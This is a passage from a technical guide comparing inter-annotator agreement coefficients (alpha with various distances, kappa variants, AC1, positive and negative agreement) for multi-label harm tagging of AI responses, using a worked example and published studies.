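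One of the 1981 methods uses Jaccard similarity, which the method's inventors called proportional overlap. The observed agreement is the average overlap between psychiatrists who diagnosed the same case. The chance agreement is the average overlap over all pairs of the 90 diagnosis sets, regardless of psychiatrist or case, as in the whole-set shuffle. If every item has the same number of annotators, the resulting kappa equals alpha with Jaccard distance, so the worked example would get 0.574, provided that two empty sets count as a match.

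For the psychiatrists, this kappa was 0.27. They often gave diagnoses with nothing in common. In one case, one psychiatrist chose an impulse-control disorder, another a conduct disorder, a third an anxiety disorder of childhood, and the fourth both a psychosexual disorder and a different anxiety category.

Moons and Vandervieren object that proportional overlap can't give categories different weights or account for a hierarchy. Alpha can do both with a suitable distance, so this is a limit of the 1981 version rather than of shuffling. They also point out that the number of pairs grows quickly. The 90 diagnosis sets form 4,005 pairs, but 10,000 responses with three annotators each would form about 450 million. A program can avoid most of this work by counting how often each distinct tag set occurs and calculating the distance between each pair of distinct sets only once.

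Kraemer's method is for ordered lists, in which a psychiatrist names the best-fitting diagnosis first, then the next best, and so on. The named diagnoses get the ranks 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the unnamed ones each get the average of the remaining ranks. Spearman's correlation between two such rankings measures agreement, and the chance level is the average correlation over all pairs of rankings in the data. On the same cases, the method gave a kappa of 0.34. Mezzich and colleagues had also proposed a method that uses intraclass correlations between rows of zeros and ones, which gave 0.35.

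Kraemer's method could work for harm annotation if the form asked annotators to put the main harm first. If they only tick boxes, all the ticked categories tie for first place, and Spearman's correlation becomes the ordinary correlation between two rows of zeros and ones. Categories that both annotators leave unticked then count as agreement. On R3, the correlation between A's and B's rows is 0.167 with five categories, and it would be 0.423 with ten more categories that nobody used. The correlation is undefined if either tag set is empty, because a row of zeros doesn't vary. These are serious drawbacks when many responses are safe.

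### One selection divided between two labels

Rosenberg and Binkowski (2004), in *Augmenting the kappa statistic to determine interannotator reliability for multiply labeled data points*, treated two labels as a single selection divided between them. Their annotators sorted 380 emails from a student computing society into ten types, such as question, answer and social chat. They could give each email a primary label and an optional secondary one.

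The method gives a label a weight of 1 if it is the only one an annotator assigns to an email. If the annotator assigns two, the primary label gets a weight p between 0.5 and 1 and the secondary label gets 1 − p. For each email, the method multiplies the two annotators' weights for each label and adds the products. The average of these sums over all emails is the observed agreement. To get the chance agreement, the method multiplies the annotators' overall label frequencies in the same way. The usual kappa formula then combines the observed and chance agreement.

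The average kappa was 0.299 when secondary labels had no weight (p = 1) and 0.281 when both labels had equal weight (p = 0.5). Rosenberg and Binkowski were more interested in how each email's agreement changed with p than in the overall figure. For 47 emails, agreement was higher at p = 0.5, mostly because annotators had chosen the same two labels in opposite order. For 58, it was higher at p = 1 because annotators agreed more on the primary label than on the secondary one. Another 183 had low agreement at every value of p, and the researchers concluded that the guidelines needed revision.

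However, augmented kappa can score identical sets below 1, and no higher than sets that only partly overlap. In the worked example with equal weights, A and B's identical sets for R1 score 0.5 × 0.5 for violence plus 0.5 × 0.5 for crime, or 0.5. Their sets for R2, {H} and {H, V}, also score 0.5. Over the five responses with at least one tag, augmented kappa is 0.31, and it would be only 0.75 if B had copied A's answers exactly.

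Marchal, Scholman and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing Annotation Quality in Multi-Label Annotations*, explain the flaw in Rosenberg and Binkowski's method, which is that it gives the kappa one would get if each annotator had to pick one of their labels at random. This makes sense if each item has one true label and annotators tick two when they are unsure which it is. It does not fit harm tags, or all of Rosenberg and Binkowski's own data, since they mention emails that plainly contain both a question and an answer.

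### Chance levels from simulation

Marchal and colleagues work on discourse relations, the links between neighboring sentences, such as reason or contrast. Two relations can hold at once, so coders may give two labels, but many later uses of the data need only one. The usual approach, which they call soft-match, keeps a label that both coders chose, discards the others and calculates Cohen's kappa on what is left. This overstates agreement because extra labels make a match more likely, but the chance level ignores them. For example, a coder who chose every label for every item would always match.

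They address this by simulating careless coders. For each item, the program randomly chooses how many labels each simulated coder assigns, based on how often the real coder gave one or two, and then chooses the labels based on how often that coder used each. It measures the agreement between the simulated coders, repeats the process many times and takes the average as the chance level. The procedure works with any measure of agreement. Boot-match counts two sets of labels as agreeing fully if they share any label. Boot-F1 uses F1, which for two sets is the same as Dice similarity.

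The researchers tested the measures on simulated datasets of 100 items with five equally likely categories. They varied the share of items with two labels from none to all, and set the share of items on which the coders had a label in common to 60%, 75% or 90%. For each combination, they created 100 datasets and estimated each dataset's chance level from 100 simulations.

With single labels only, coders who agreed on 60%, 75% and 90% of items had corrected agreement of 0.50, 0.69 and 0.87. When every item had two labels, the chance level for boot-match rose from 0.20 to 0.70, the same figure that simple counting gives in the first table of this section. Coders who shared a label on 60% of items then scored below zero, and those who shared one on 75% scored 0.17. Sharing a label on 90% of items scored about 0.67, roughly the score for 75% with single labels. The soft-match chance level stayed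 at 0.21 throughout, so it did not reflect this effect at all. With ten categories instead of five, the chance level for double labels was 0.38, and sharing a label on 75% of items scored 0.60.

Augmented kappa erred in the other direction, understating agreement. It had already dropped to 0.49 when annotators shared a label on 90% of items and assigned two labels to only a quarter of them. Part of the drop was justified, because the simulation picked the extra labels at random, but part came from the penalty that even identical pairs of labels incur.

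The researchers then applied the measures to real data. Two experts had labeled 884 short continuations of a text, assigning each at most two of 19 categories. One expert gave two labels to 11.4% of the items and the other to 65.5%, although both had the same instructions.

| Measure | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-match | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
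| Boot-match | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Boot-F1 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Augmented kappa | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

The gap between 0.68 and 0.50 arises because the experts usually shared at least one label but often disagreed about whether to add a second and which one. Boot-match doesn't measure this disagreement, because Marchal and colleagues designed it to judge the reliability of a single final label. In the worked example, it would count R2 and R3 as complete agreement, just like R1, so it can't show that annotators agree on the full set of harms. Boot-F1 is suitable in principle and closely resembles Krippendorff's multi-valued alpha, since both combine Dice distance with redrawn categories.

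Boot-F1 differs from alpha mainly in that it simulates each annotator separately, as Cohen's kappa does, while alpha uses a common pool. Krippendorff argues for the pool because a test of whether annotations are reproducible has to treat annotators as interchangeable. With separate simulations, a difference in habits such as 11.4% against 65.5% becomes part of the chance level and so lowers the coefficient less. The choice hardly matters in the worked example, where A ticked seven boxes and B eight. Pairing each of A's sets with each of B's gives a Dice-based coefficient of 0.598, compared with 0.593 for a common pool with replacement. The pool is the better choice for a safety team that wants to replace one annotator with another, because the team needs to know whether they differ in how readily they tick boxes.

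Menzner and Leidner object that a simulated chance level is harder to interpret than one from a formula. It also varies slightly from run to run. Neither problem is serious if the project publishes its code and runs enough simulations.

### Harms that tend to occur together

Every model that redraws categories breaks up combinations, but harm categories do not combine at random. A scam that collects bank details involves both crime and privacy, and a threat against an ethnic group involves both violence and hate. Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of a large set of responses are scams, correctly tagged {C, P}, and the other half are threats, correctly tagged {V, H}. Two annotators know that the harms come in these pairs, but each chooses between them by tossing a coin for every response, without reading it.

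The two annotators will assign identical sets to half of the responses and sets with no category in common to the other half. Their tags are unrelated to the content of the responses, so a good coefficient should be 0. Whole-set shuffling gives 0 under every distance, because the random pairs it creates are just like the real ones. Redrawing also creates sets such as {C, H}, which neither annotator would choose.

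| Distance | Observed disagreement | Expected, whole-set shuffling | Expected, redrawn categories | Alpha with redrawn categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.40 |
| MASI | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.759 | 0.34 |
| Jaccard | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.18 |
| Dice | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Hamming, list of five | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |

With exact-match distance, redrawing gives the coin-tossers an alpha of 0.40 because they know which harms go together. With Dice or Hamming distance, their alpha is zero. When all sets have the same size, the average of either distance depends only on the average number of shared categories, which depends on how common each category is, not on how the categories combine. With Hamming distance, the combinations don't affect the expected disagreement even when set sizes vary, because each category with prevalence p contributes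 2p(1 − p) before the small-sample correction, as Menzner and Leidner show. Chance models for single yes/no decisions, such as fixed baselines or Gwet's AC1, can therefore also be used with Hamming distance.

Dice distance does not give this protection when some harms tend to appear in larger sets than others. If half the responses have the tags {S} and the other half {V, C}, redrawing categories with Dice distance gives an expected disagreement of 0.528 instead of 0.500, and annotators who choose between the two sets by coin toss get an alpha of 0.05 instead of 0. This error is small, so the 1992 form of multi-valued alpha is unlikely to mislead anyone badly. Combining redrawn categories with Jaccard, MASI or exact-match distance is riskier.

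Whole-set shuffling is the better model of chance for harm annotation. If crime always accompanies violence, the second tick adds no information, and shuffling whole sets gives no credit for it. This is also right if the pairing is only a habit that both annotators share, such as ticking crime for every violent response without checking whether anyone broke a law. Whole-set shuffling is also simpler to calculate, and standard software already does it. Marchal and colleagues' simulations can provide the same benefit if they draw whole sets for each coder instead of separate labels.

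Redrawing is still useful for checking how strongly the categories depend on each other. In the worked example, three of the five two-tag sets are violence and crime, whereas redrawing would produce that pair only 23% of the time. With exact-match distance and replacement in both models, the expected disagreement is 0.847 for shuffling and 0.909 for redrawing. In real data, a large gap between these two values means that annotators mostly choose among a few fixed bundles of harms.

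## Agreement category by category

An overall alpha of 0.6 may mean that annotators agree moderately well about every harm, or that they agree almost perfectly about violence and not at all about self-harm. To find out which, a safety team can treat each category as its own yes/no question and calculate a separate alpha for it. When the overall alpha uses Hamming distance, it is a weighted average of these separate alphas.

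### The overall alpha as a weighted average

Violence shows how the calculation works. A ticked it for R1 and R3, and B ticked it for R1 and R2, so they disagree on two of the six responses, an observed disagreement of 0.333. Together they made twelve decisions about violence, four ticks and eight blanks. Of the 66 possible pairs of decisions, 4 × 8 = 32 combine a tick with a blank, so the expected disagreement is 32/66, or 0.485. Alpha for violence is therefore 1 − 0.333/0.485 = 0.313.

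| Category | Ticks (of 12) | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 4 | 0.333 | 0.485 | 0.313 | 25.2% |
| Hate | 2 | 0 | 0.303 | 1 | 15.7% |
| Crime | 5 | 0.167 | 0.530 | 0.686 | 27.6% |
| Privacy | 2 | 0.333 | 0.303 | −0.100 | 15.7% |
| Self-harm | 2 | 0 | 0.303 | 1 | 15.7% |
| Mean of the column | 3 | 0.167 | 0.385 | 0.580 | |

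Because Hamming distance counts every category equally, the overall observed disagreement is the mean of the five observed disagreements, and the same holds for the expected disagreement. If o, e and α are the observed disagreement, expected disagreement and alpha of a single category, then o = e(1 − α), and

overall alpha = 1 − Σo / Σe = Σeα / Σe.

Each category's weight is its expected disagreement. In the example, the weighted average is 0.567, the same as the result for Hamming distance with whole-set shuffling. The unweighted mean is 0.580.

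This result comes from Menzner and Leidner. For a category with prevalence p, the expected disagreement is 2p(1 − p), the probability that one of two random decisions is a tick and the other a blank. Alpha multiplies this by a small-sample correction, here 12/11. The correction is the same for every category, so it cancels out of the weights. Menzner and Leidner leave it out, which lowers the overall coefficient in the example to 0.528 but makes almost no difference in a large dataset. They call their version Multi-Label Agreement, but state that it is not an independent coefficient.

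The weight 2p(1 − p) is largest for a category that annotators tick half the time and shrinks towards zero as the category becomes rarer. Suppose four categories each have a prevalence of 10% and an alpha of 0.8, while self-harm has a prevalence of 0.1%. The weights are 0.18 for each of the four and 0.002 for self-harm. The overall alpha is 0.798 if the annotators agree about self-harm no better than chance and 0.801 if they agree perfectly. It barely changes with agreement on the harm that may matter most. In the OpenAI data that Markov and colleagues sampled, the prevalence of self-harm was below 0.1%.

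Severity weights do little to increase a rare category's influence. Tripling the weight of self-harm in the distance function raises its share of the total from 0.3% to 0.8%, and the weight would have to be multiplied by 90 to match the influence of one common category. Moons and Vandervieren's kappa also lets users weight categories, but a team using it to give a rare harm more influence has to account for prevalence when choosing the weights.

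A plain mean gives every category equal weight. In the same invented case, the mean would be 0.64 if agreement on self-harm were at chance level and 0.84 if it were perfect. A few ticks can change the mean substantially because alphas for rare categories are unstable. If B had overlooked the self-harm in R4, alpha for that category would have dropped from 1 to 0, the plain mean from 0.580 to 0.380, and the weighted average from 0.567 to 0.441. Neither average replaces a list of each category's alpha and prevalence. A team that can't tolerate unreliable labels for self-harm should set a minimum alpha for that category rather than rely on an average.

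### Whether joint omissions should count

A and B made the same decision in 25 of 30 cases, and in 20 of those 25, neither assigned the category. Researchers have long disagreed about whether such matches are evidence of agreement, and both sides have good arguments when it comes to harm annotation.

One argument for counting agreement on blank boxes is that deciding a harm is absent is part of the annotator's job. An annotator may need to think before leaving the self-harm box blank for a response about the safe dose of a painkiller, and a filter that blocks self-harm content needs reliable negative examples as much as positive ones. Menzner and Leidner compare this to aircraft engineers with a checklist of possible defects. Almost all the boxes should stay empty, and the engineers inspect the aircraft to confirm this.

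One argument against counting joint omissions as agreement is that most of them involve no thought. No annotator has to consider whether a cake recipe violates privacy. Menzner and Leidner give the example of a drawing that can look like either a rabbit or a duck. People may disagree about which animal it shows, but they all agree that it isn't a horse, and the longer the list of other animals, the higher their raw agreement.

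Radiologists have a version of the problem in which the joint omissions are not even countable. They report the abnormalities they see on a scan and don't list the thousands they don't see. Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues (2017), in *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*, took the formula for Cohen's kappa and let the number of joint negatives grow without limit. If both readers report d findings and only one reader reports another b + c, kappa approaches

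2d / (b + c + 2d).

For example, in full-body MRI scans of 84 children, two radiologists found 249 distinct lesions, of which both reported 173. With no joint negatives, kappa would be −0.129. If each child had 17 places where a lesion could occur, the largest number found in any one child, kappa would be 0.789. With 95 places, the number of different sites in the whole sample, it would be 0.815. Kappa approaches 0.820 as the number of joint negatives grows, so the exact number barely matters once it is large.

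Carpentier and colleagues put all possible findings into one two-by-two table. If a team does the same with its harm tags, treating every box as a separate yes/no decision, kappa depends on the length of the category list. For A and B, kappa is 0.556 with five categories and 0.637 with ten more that nobody uses, and it approaches 0.667 as the list grows. Using a single table implies that a random annotator is equally likely to tick any box, including those for harms that never occur. Alpha with Hamming distance keeps the prevalence of each category separate and stays at 0.567.

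The limiting formula is better known as positive agreement, the share of all ticks that the other annotator matched. Negative agreement is the same share for blanks. Both are easy to calculate for each category, and de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013) recommend them to doctors in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*.

| Category | Positive agreement | Negative agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 0.50 | 0.75 |
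| Hate | 1 | 1 |
| Crime | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Privacy | 0 | 0.80 |
| Self-harm | 1 | 1 |
| All boxes together | 0.67 | 0.89 |

When either A or B left privacy blank, the other also left it blank four times out of five, but they never both ticked it. The raw agreement of 0.67 doesn't show this difference.

Leaving aside the small-sample correction, 1 minus positive agreement equals (1 − alpha)(1 − p), and 1 minus negative agreement equals (1 − alpha)p, where p is the proportion of all annotators' judgements that assign the category. When p is 0.1%, alpha and positive agreement are almost the same number, and negative agreement is close to 1 however much the annotators disagree about which responses belong in the category. For rare harms, counting joint omissions as agreement therefore makes little difference to alpha, but it makes a large difference to raw agreement and to coefficients that correct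 for chance differently.

Negative agreement is worth reporting if the form requires annotators to answer yes or no for every category. Positive agreement is safer to report for a tick-all-that-apply form, because its blanks are ambiguous. It measures how often a second annotator would tick a category that the first one ticked, which is what a team most wants to know about a rare harm.

### The prevalence effect and rival baselines

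Categories with identical raw agreement can have very different alphas and kappas. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model mark features such as apologies and moral principles in 77 refusals by other models, and compared its marks with labels that two people had settled on. For each of five features, the model's marks differed from the human labels in three refusals, so raw agreement was 96.1%, but the kappas were 0.552, 0.646, 0.648, 0.708 and 0.917. It follows that the feature with the lowest kappa was present in only three or four refusals, and the one with the highest in somewhat under thirty. Neither the model nor the people marked a sixth feature, hedging, in any refusal, so raw agreement and chance agreement were both 100% and kappa was undefined.

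The coefficient can fall below zero even when raters agree in most cases. In *Evaluating Locally Run Large Language Models*, ear, nose and throat consultants judged whether a model's answers would have influenced their own decisions. Their ratings matched in 91.7% of cases, but Fleiss' kappa was −0.028.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, regards such results as a fault in the coefficients. In one example, two raters check 125 people for a trait. Both find it in 118 people, and they disagree about the other 7. They agree on 94.4% of the people, but Scott's pi, the two-annotator coefficient with pooled label frequencies, is −0.03.

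The example looks less paradoxical if "present" and "absent" are swapped. It then describes a rare harm that two annotators marked seven times between them, never for the same response, so positive agreement is zero. A team collecting examples of that harm would have none that both annotators marked, and a coefficient near zero is a fair summary.

Gwet's alternative, AC1, uses the same formula as kappa and pi but a different baseline, the level of agreement that counts as chance.

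A third option fixes the baseline at 0.5 for every yes/no question. It goes by several names, including G-index and PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa).

| Baseline | Formula | Value at p = 50% | Value at p = 1% | Weight of a category in the overall coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, as in alpha | p² + (1 − p)² | 0.50 | 0.98 | 2p(1 − p) |
| AC1 | 2p(1 − p) | 0.50 | 0.02 | p² + (1 − p)² |
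| Fixed | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | equal for all |

The pooled baseline assumes that annotators who label at random still rarely tick a rare harm, so two of them nearly always agree that it is absent. Gwet instead assumes that annotators know the answer for most items and guess on the rest by tossing a fair coin. If at least one of them guesses, they agree half the time, so chance agreement is half the probability of a guess. The data don't show who guessed, so Gwet estimates this probability as 4p(1 − p), where p is the share of ticks. The estimate is 1 when ticks and blanks are equally common and close to 0 when a category is very rare. The AC1 baseline is half the estimate, or 2p(1 − p). As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out, this baseline can never exceed 0.5, even if some of the annotators label everything at random.

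Annotators may seldom tick a harm and still find it hard to judge, so its rarity doesn't show that they are certain about it. Suppose two annotators each tick self-harm for a random 1% of responses without reading any of them. They agree 98% of the time. The pooled coefficient is 0, as it should be, but the fixed baseline gives 0.96 and AC1 gives 0.98.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, note that 2p(1 − p) is the rate at which independent annotators would disagree. AC1 therefore compares agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. In their example, two raters each rate 90% of the items positive and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible with those rates. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. They also reject Gwet's claim that AC1 is less biased, because Gwet measured bias against a "true" reliability defined by the same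 guessing model. They warn against applying the verbal labels often used for kappa, such as "substantial", to AC1, whose values tend to be much higher. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same warning.

Gwet's one argument that deserves an answer is that pi and kappa seem unfair to annotators when a harm is rare. If annotators recognise its presence and absence equally well, their raw agreement does not depend on how common it is, but pi and kappa fall as it becomes rarer. Menzner and Leidner simulated this case with annotators who had a 10% chance of getting each decision wrong. The pooled coefficient was 0.63 when the true prevalence was 50% and 0.52 when it was 20%, while AC1 rose from 0.65 to 0.71.

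At a prevalence of 1%, their formulas give a pooled coefficient of 0.07 and an AC1 of 0.78. With a 10% error rate, these annotators would tick 10.8% of the responses, and only one tick in twelve would be right. The annotators are as skilled as before, but their ticks are much less reliable, and only the pooled coefficient reflects this. That makes the pooled coefficient the better choice for harm labels, which are mostly rare and useful mainly for the cases they pick out.

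### The length of the category list

The baseline also determines whether unused categories affect the result. Menzner and Leidner took four sentences from news articles that three annotators had checked for 31 types of bias. The annotators ticked a type in 28 of 372 decisions and never used 20 of the types. The table gives the results with all 31 types and without the 20 unused ones.

| | All 31 categories | The 11 that annotators used |
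|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.914 | 0.758 |
| Pooled baseline | 0.232 | 0.232 |
| AC1 | 0.903 | 0.646 |
| Fixed baseline of 0.5 | 0.828 | 0.515 |

Four sentences are far too few for any conclusion about these annotators, as Menzner and Leidner say, but the arithmetic would be similar in a larger dataset. With the pooled baseline, a category that nobody ticks has a weight of zero. With AC1 and the fixed baseline, it counts as a category with perfect agreement, and in AC1 it has the largest weight any category can have. A team could therefore raise either coefficient by adding harms that never occur in its data. Ten unused categories would raise A and B's AC1 from 0.742 to 0.937 and their fixed-baseline coefficient from 0.667 to 0.889.

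It is also unsafe to delete unused categories afterwards. If the annotators considered all 31 types, the full list describes their task, and shortening it changes what the coefficient measures. Menzner and Leidner recommend fixing both the list and the baseline before annotation starts, so that nobody can choose them for their effect on the result.

They also calculate how low agreement could have gone, given the number of ticks in each category. Agreement is lowest when a category's ticks are spread as evenly as possible over the items, so that they coincide as seldom as possible. In the bias example, raw agreement could not have been below 0.849, so the lowest possible value is −0.34 for the pooled coefficient, 0.70 for the fixed baseline and 0.83 for AC1. The AC1 of 0.903 is therefore less impressive than it looks, because it is only about 0.07 above its minimum. Under all three baselines,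 the annotators had 57% of the disagreement possible with that number of ticks.

A and B disagreed on 5 decisions, out of a possible maximum of 15, one for each tick. With two annotators and no category above 50% prevalence, subtracting this ratio from 1 always gives the positive agreement for all boxes together, here 1 − 5/15 = 0.667. This is a convenient way to explain positive agreement to readers who distrust chance corrections.

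Measures without a chance baseline are the hardest to interpret. Some projects report the average MASI similarity between annotators without correcting for chance. Menzner and Leidner simulated annotators who chose at random whether to tick each box, in groups of 3, 5 or 10, with 20 to 100 items and 5 to 25 categories. Each row of the table shows averages over 540 simulated datasets.

| Prevalence | Pooled baseline | AC1 | Fixed baseline | MASI similarity |
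|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.007 | 0.529 | 0.359 | 0.354 |
| 50% | −0.005 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.547 |
| 80% | −0.004 | 0.532 | 0.362 | 0.791 |

Annotators who ignore the text can therefore reach a MASI similarity of 0.5. The three annotators of the news sentences reached 0.509. Alpha with MASI distance corrects for this chance agreement.

### Swaps, omissions and over-tagging

Splitting tag sets into categories loses the connection between decisions about the same response. On R5, A ticked privacy and B ticked crime. They apparently noticed the same problem and filed it under different headings. If B had left R5 blank and ticked crime for R6 instead, each annotator would have found a harm that the other missed altogether. But privacy and crime would each still have one tick that the other annotator did not confirm, so every alpha in the first table would stay the same, as would the overall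 0.567.

Clarifying the boundary between privacy and crime in the guidelines, or instructing annotators to tick both, would help when one annotator ticks privacy and another ticks crime, but not when an annotator overlooks a harm.

Alpha with Jaccard distance does fall, from 0.574 to 0.378, because one complete mismatch has become two. But it doesn't show which categories are involved, and a drop of that size could have many other causes. Finding the cause requires a table of exchanges, which gives, for each pair of categories, the number of responses for which one annotator ticked only the first and the other ticked only the second. A and B exchanged privacy and crime on R5, and violence and privacy on R3. These two exchanges account for four of their five disputed decisions. The fifth is B's extra tick for violence on R2, which isn't part of an exchange.

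Bhowmick, Mitra and Basu (2008) tabulated disagreements about emotions in *An Agreement Measure for Determining Inter-Annotator Reliability of Human Judgements*. They asked ten people to mark which of six emotions each of 1,000 sentences from the *Times of India* expressed or evoked, choosing as many as applied, and analysed the work of the three who finished. Comparing these annotators in pairs, they counted 273 disagreements about fear, 229 about disgust, 207 about anger and between 110 and 178 about each of the other three emotions. The annotators most often swapped anger and disgust, with one marking anger and the other disgust in 39 cases. They swapped fear with anger 28 times, with disgust 28 times and with happiness only twice.

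Bhowmick and colleagues attribute the confusion to how close these emotions are in psychological models. That fits anger and disgust well, but it can't be the main explanation for fear. The exchanges involving fear total 94, at most about a third of the 273 disagreements. In the rest, one annotator marked fear and the other marked nothing in its place. A team with such results should review when annotators should mark fear at all before it rewrites the boundary between fear and disgust.

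Exchange counts also need to be compared with chance, because disputes about two frequently disputed categories will coincide more often. If disputes about anger and disgust fell on sentences independently and went in either direction equally often, we would expect about 8 exchanges in the 3,000 comparisons. There were 39, about five times as many. For fear and happiness, we would expect between 6 and 7 exchanges, and there were 2.

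The same paper proposes a coefficient, Am, that works with pairs of categories instead of single ones. Five categories form ten pairs. Two annotators agree on a pair only if they made the same choice for both categories, and they also count as agreeing when both ticked neither. A and B agree on 42 of 60 pairs, or 0.700. This is lower than their raw agreement of 0.833 on single boxes because a disagreement on one box causes disagreement on all four pairs that include it.

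The published formula for chance agreement makes the chance level too high because it treats "only the first" and "only the second" as one outcome, although the observed agreement keeps them apart. Two annotators who toss a coin for every box would get an Am of −0.2 instead of 0. Menzner and Leidner got an average of 0 for such annotators, so their program presumably treats these outcomes the same way in observed and chance agreement. For A and B, Am is 0.426 with the published formula and 0.498 with the two outcomes kept apart. For the emotion data, Bhowmick and colleagues report 0.738 in their results and 0.72 in their conclusion, and 0.72 fits the averages of their three pairs of annotators better.

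Am is a weak detector of swaps. Moving B's crime tick from R5 to R6 changes the corrected figure only from 0.498 to 0.470. Observed agreement depends only on how many boxes are in dispute on each response, so it would be the same as for the swap if A had ticked both privacy and crime on R5 and B had ticked neither. Am uses some information that single categories lack, but the exchange table from the same study is much more useful.

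Over-tagging is easier to find, by counting each annotator's ticks in each category. A and B both ticked violence twice but disagree about it on two responses, so the cause can't be that one of them ticks it more readily. For crime, A has two ticks and B has three, and the only dispute is over B's extra tick. In general, two annotators must have at least as many disputes about a category as the difference between their totals. If one ticks hate 50 times and the other 20 times, at least 30 disputes come from their different thresholds, however well they understand the definition. Comparing annotators' average number of tags per response is a quick first check. It would have shown that one of the two discourse experts in Marchal and colleagues' data gave second labels almost six times as often as the other. If both annotators over-tag alike, their counts match, and only an audit can reveal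 the problem.

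## Safe responses and the empty set

A and B both found no harm in R6. The calculations so far counted this as a match by convention, because Jaccard, Dice and MASI distance are 0/0 for two empty sets. Other conventions are possible, and if most responses in a sample are safe, the choice of convention can affect alpha more than the choice of distance.

### Three conventions

The convention behind the earlier figures sets the distance between two empty sets to zero. A second convention leaves out responses with empty sets. A third puts a "safe" tag into every empty set, so two annotators who find no harm share their only tag.

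Setting the distance between two empty sets to zero gives the same alpha as adding a safe tag under exact-match, Jaccard, Dice and MASI distance, because {safe}, like the empty set, then has a distance of 0 from itself and 1 from any set of harms. Under Hamming distance, the safe tag adds a sixth box on which A and B agree perfectly, and alpha rises from 0.567 to 0.626. Multi-valued alpha rises from 0.614 to 0.619 because redrawing the categories now produces impossible sets such as {safe, V}.

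The main benefit of a safe tag is that a blank form can only mean the annotator has not answered. An annotator who finds no harm has to tick a box, as with the "none of the above" entry on Kou and colleagues' list.

Safe responses can be excluded in two ways. The first drops only the responses that both annotators call safe. The second drops every empty set, so a response counts only if at least two annotators found harm in it. Both methods give the same result for A and B, who never disagree about whether a response is safe. Excluding R6, which both call safe, lowers Jaccard alpha from 0.574 to 0.458 and MASI alpha from 0.518 to 0.400. The methods differ when only one annotator finds harm in a response, as with the five responses added in the last column of the table, which A tags {V} and B leaves empty.

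| Convention | Jaccard alpha, R1 to R6 | With five more responses, {V} against empty |
|---|---|---|
| Distance zero | 0.574 | 0.169 |
| "Safe" as a category | 0.574 | 0.169 |
| Drop responses both call safe | 0.458 | 0.098 |
| Drop every empty set | 0.458 | 0.458 |

Dropping every empty set removes all five new disagreements. Dropping only the responses both annotators call safe keeps those disagreements, but alpha is then no longer zero for annotators who guess. Suppose two annotators each flag a random 10% of 1,000 responses and give each flagged response one of five categories at random. On average, both flag 10 responses, only one flags 180, and neither flags 810. Without those 810, Jaccard alpha is about −0.37, because dropping them removes most of the chance agreements and none of the disagreements. If they are kept and the distance between two empty sets is zero, alpha is 0, as it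 should be.

Setting the distance between two empty sets to zero is therefore the best convention when reporting a single coefficient. Dropping every empty set is defensible only if a second coefficient measures the disagreements this leaves out.

### "No harm found" and "not annotated"

Published methods differ on the distance between two empty sets. Tamme, Hantel and Schepers set it to zero in *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026). They had eight language models code 13,166 short interview passages, allowing several codes per passage, and measured agreement with MASI alpha. When the models used codebooks they had written themselves, they left between a quarter and two fifths of the passages uncoded. If 30% of all sets are empty, pairs with exactly one empty set contribute at least 46% of the expected disagreement, so almost half of what alpha measures is whether to code a passage at all. Tamme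 and colleagues advise reading alpha together with the share of coded passages.

Some of the study's empty sets came from failed outputs rather than decisions that no code applied. When a model skipped a passage in an otherwise valid answer, the program recorded the passage as uncoded, so two models that skipped the same passage counted as agreeing. The program also discarded codes that were not in the codebook, which could leave an empty set where a model had assigned codes. Harm projects that use language models as annotators face the same risk and should store failed outputs as missing. They should also copy the study's practice of including in every codebook a code for relevant content that fits no other code. Without a similar "other harm" box, an empty set may also mean that the annotator saw a harm the list doesn't include.

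González-Prieto, Perez and colleagues (2020) drop every empty set in *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement*. Their general formula for alpha counts pairs of labels from different coders, and an empty set has no labels to pair. They use the same symbol for a coder who did not judge an item and one who judged it and assigned nothing. An appendix to *Why are many businesses instilling a DevOps culture into their organization?* (2020) also equates the two, stating that judges who did not vote on an item "voted it as empty". With two annotators, dropping empty sets would discard every response in which one saw a harm and the other saw none.

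In NLTK, a missing annotation is a row that isn't in the data, and its alpha function ignores any item with fewer than two rows. An empty set is a row with nothing in its label field, which causes a division by zero under Jaccard or MASI distance. Adding a safe tag to these rows avoids the error. Deleting them also avoids it, but this turns "no harm found" into "not annotated" and hides all disagreements about whether a response is safe.

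Lippincott's program can make the opposite mistake when it reads annotations from a text file. It turns a blank label field into a set containing one blank label, which acts as a safe tag. If B had never opened R6 and the file had a blank there, the program would report a Jaccard alpha of 0.574 instead of 0.458. Drake's package, mvalpha, avoids both mistakes because it has separate codes for the two cases.

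Alpha has no agreed value when both annotators call every response safe, because observed and expected disagreement are both zero and their ratio is 0/0. NLTK returns 1. *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units* (Krippendorff, 2006) sets alpha to 0 by definition, because the data have no variance. If one annotator then ticks violence for one response, alpha is exactly 0 by calculation, however many responses there are. A team using NLTK would see alpha drop from 1 to 0 because of that single tick. It is better to report alpha as undefined and give the number of responses, since a sample without harmful responses can't show whether annotators would recognise one.

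### The effect of the share of safe responses

If the distance between two empty sets is zero, alpha depends heavily on how many safe responses the sample contains. The table keeps A and B's tags for R1 to R5 and changes only the number of additional responses that both annotators call safe.

| Responses both call safe | Exact match | MASI | Jaccard | Dice | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.341 | 0.400 | 0.458 | 0.515 | 0.536 |
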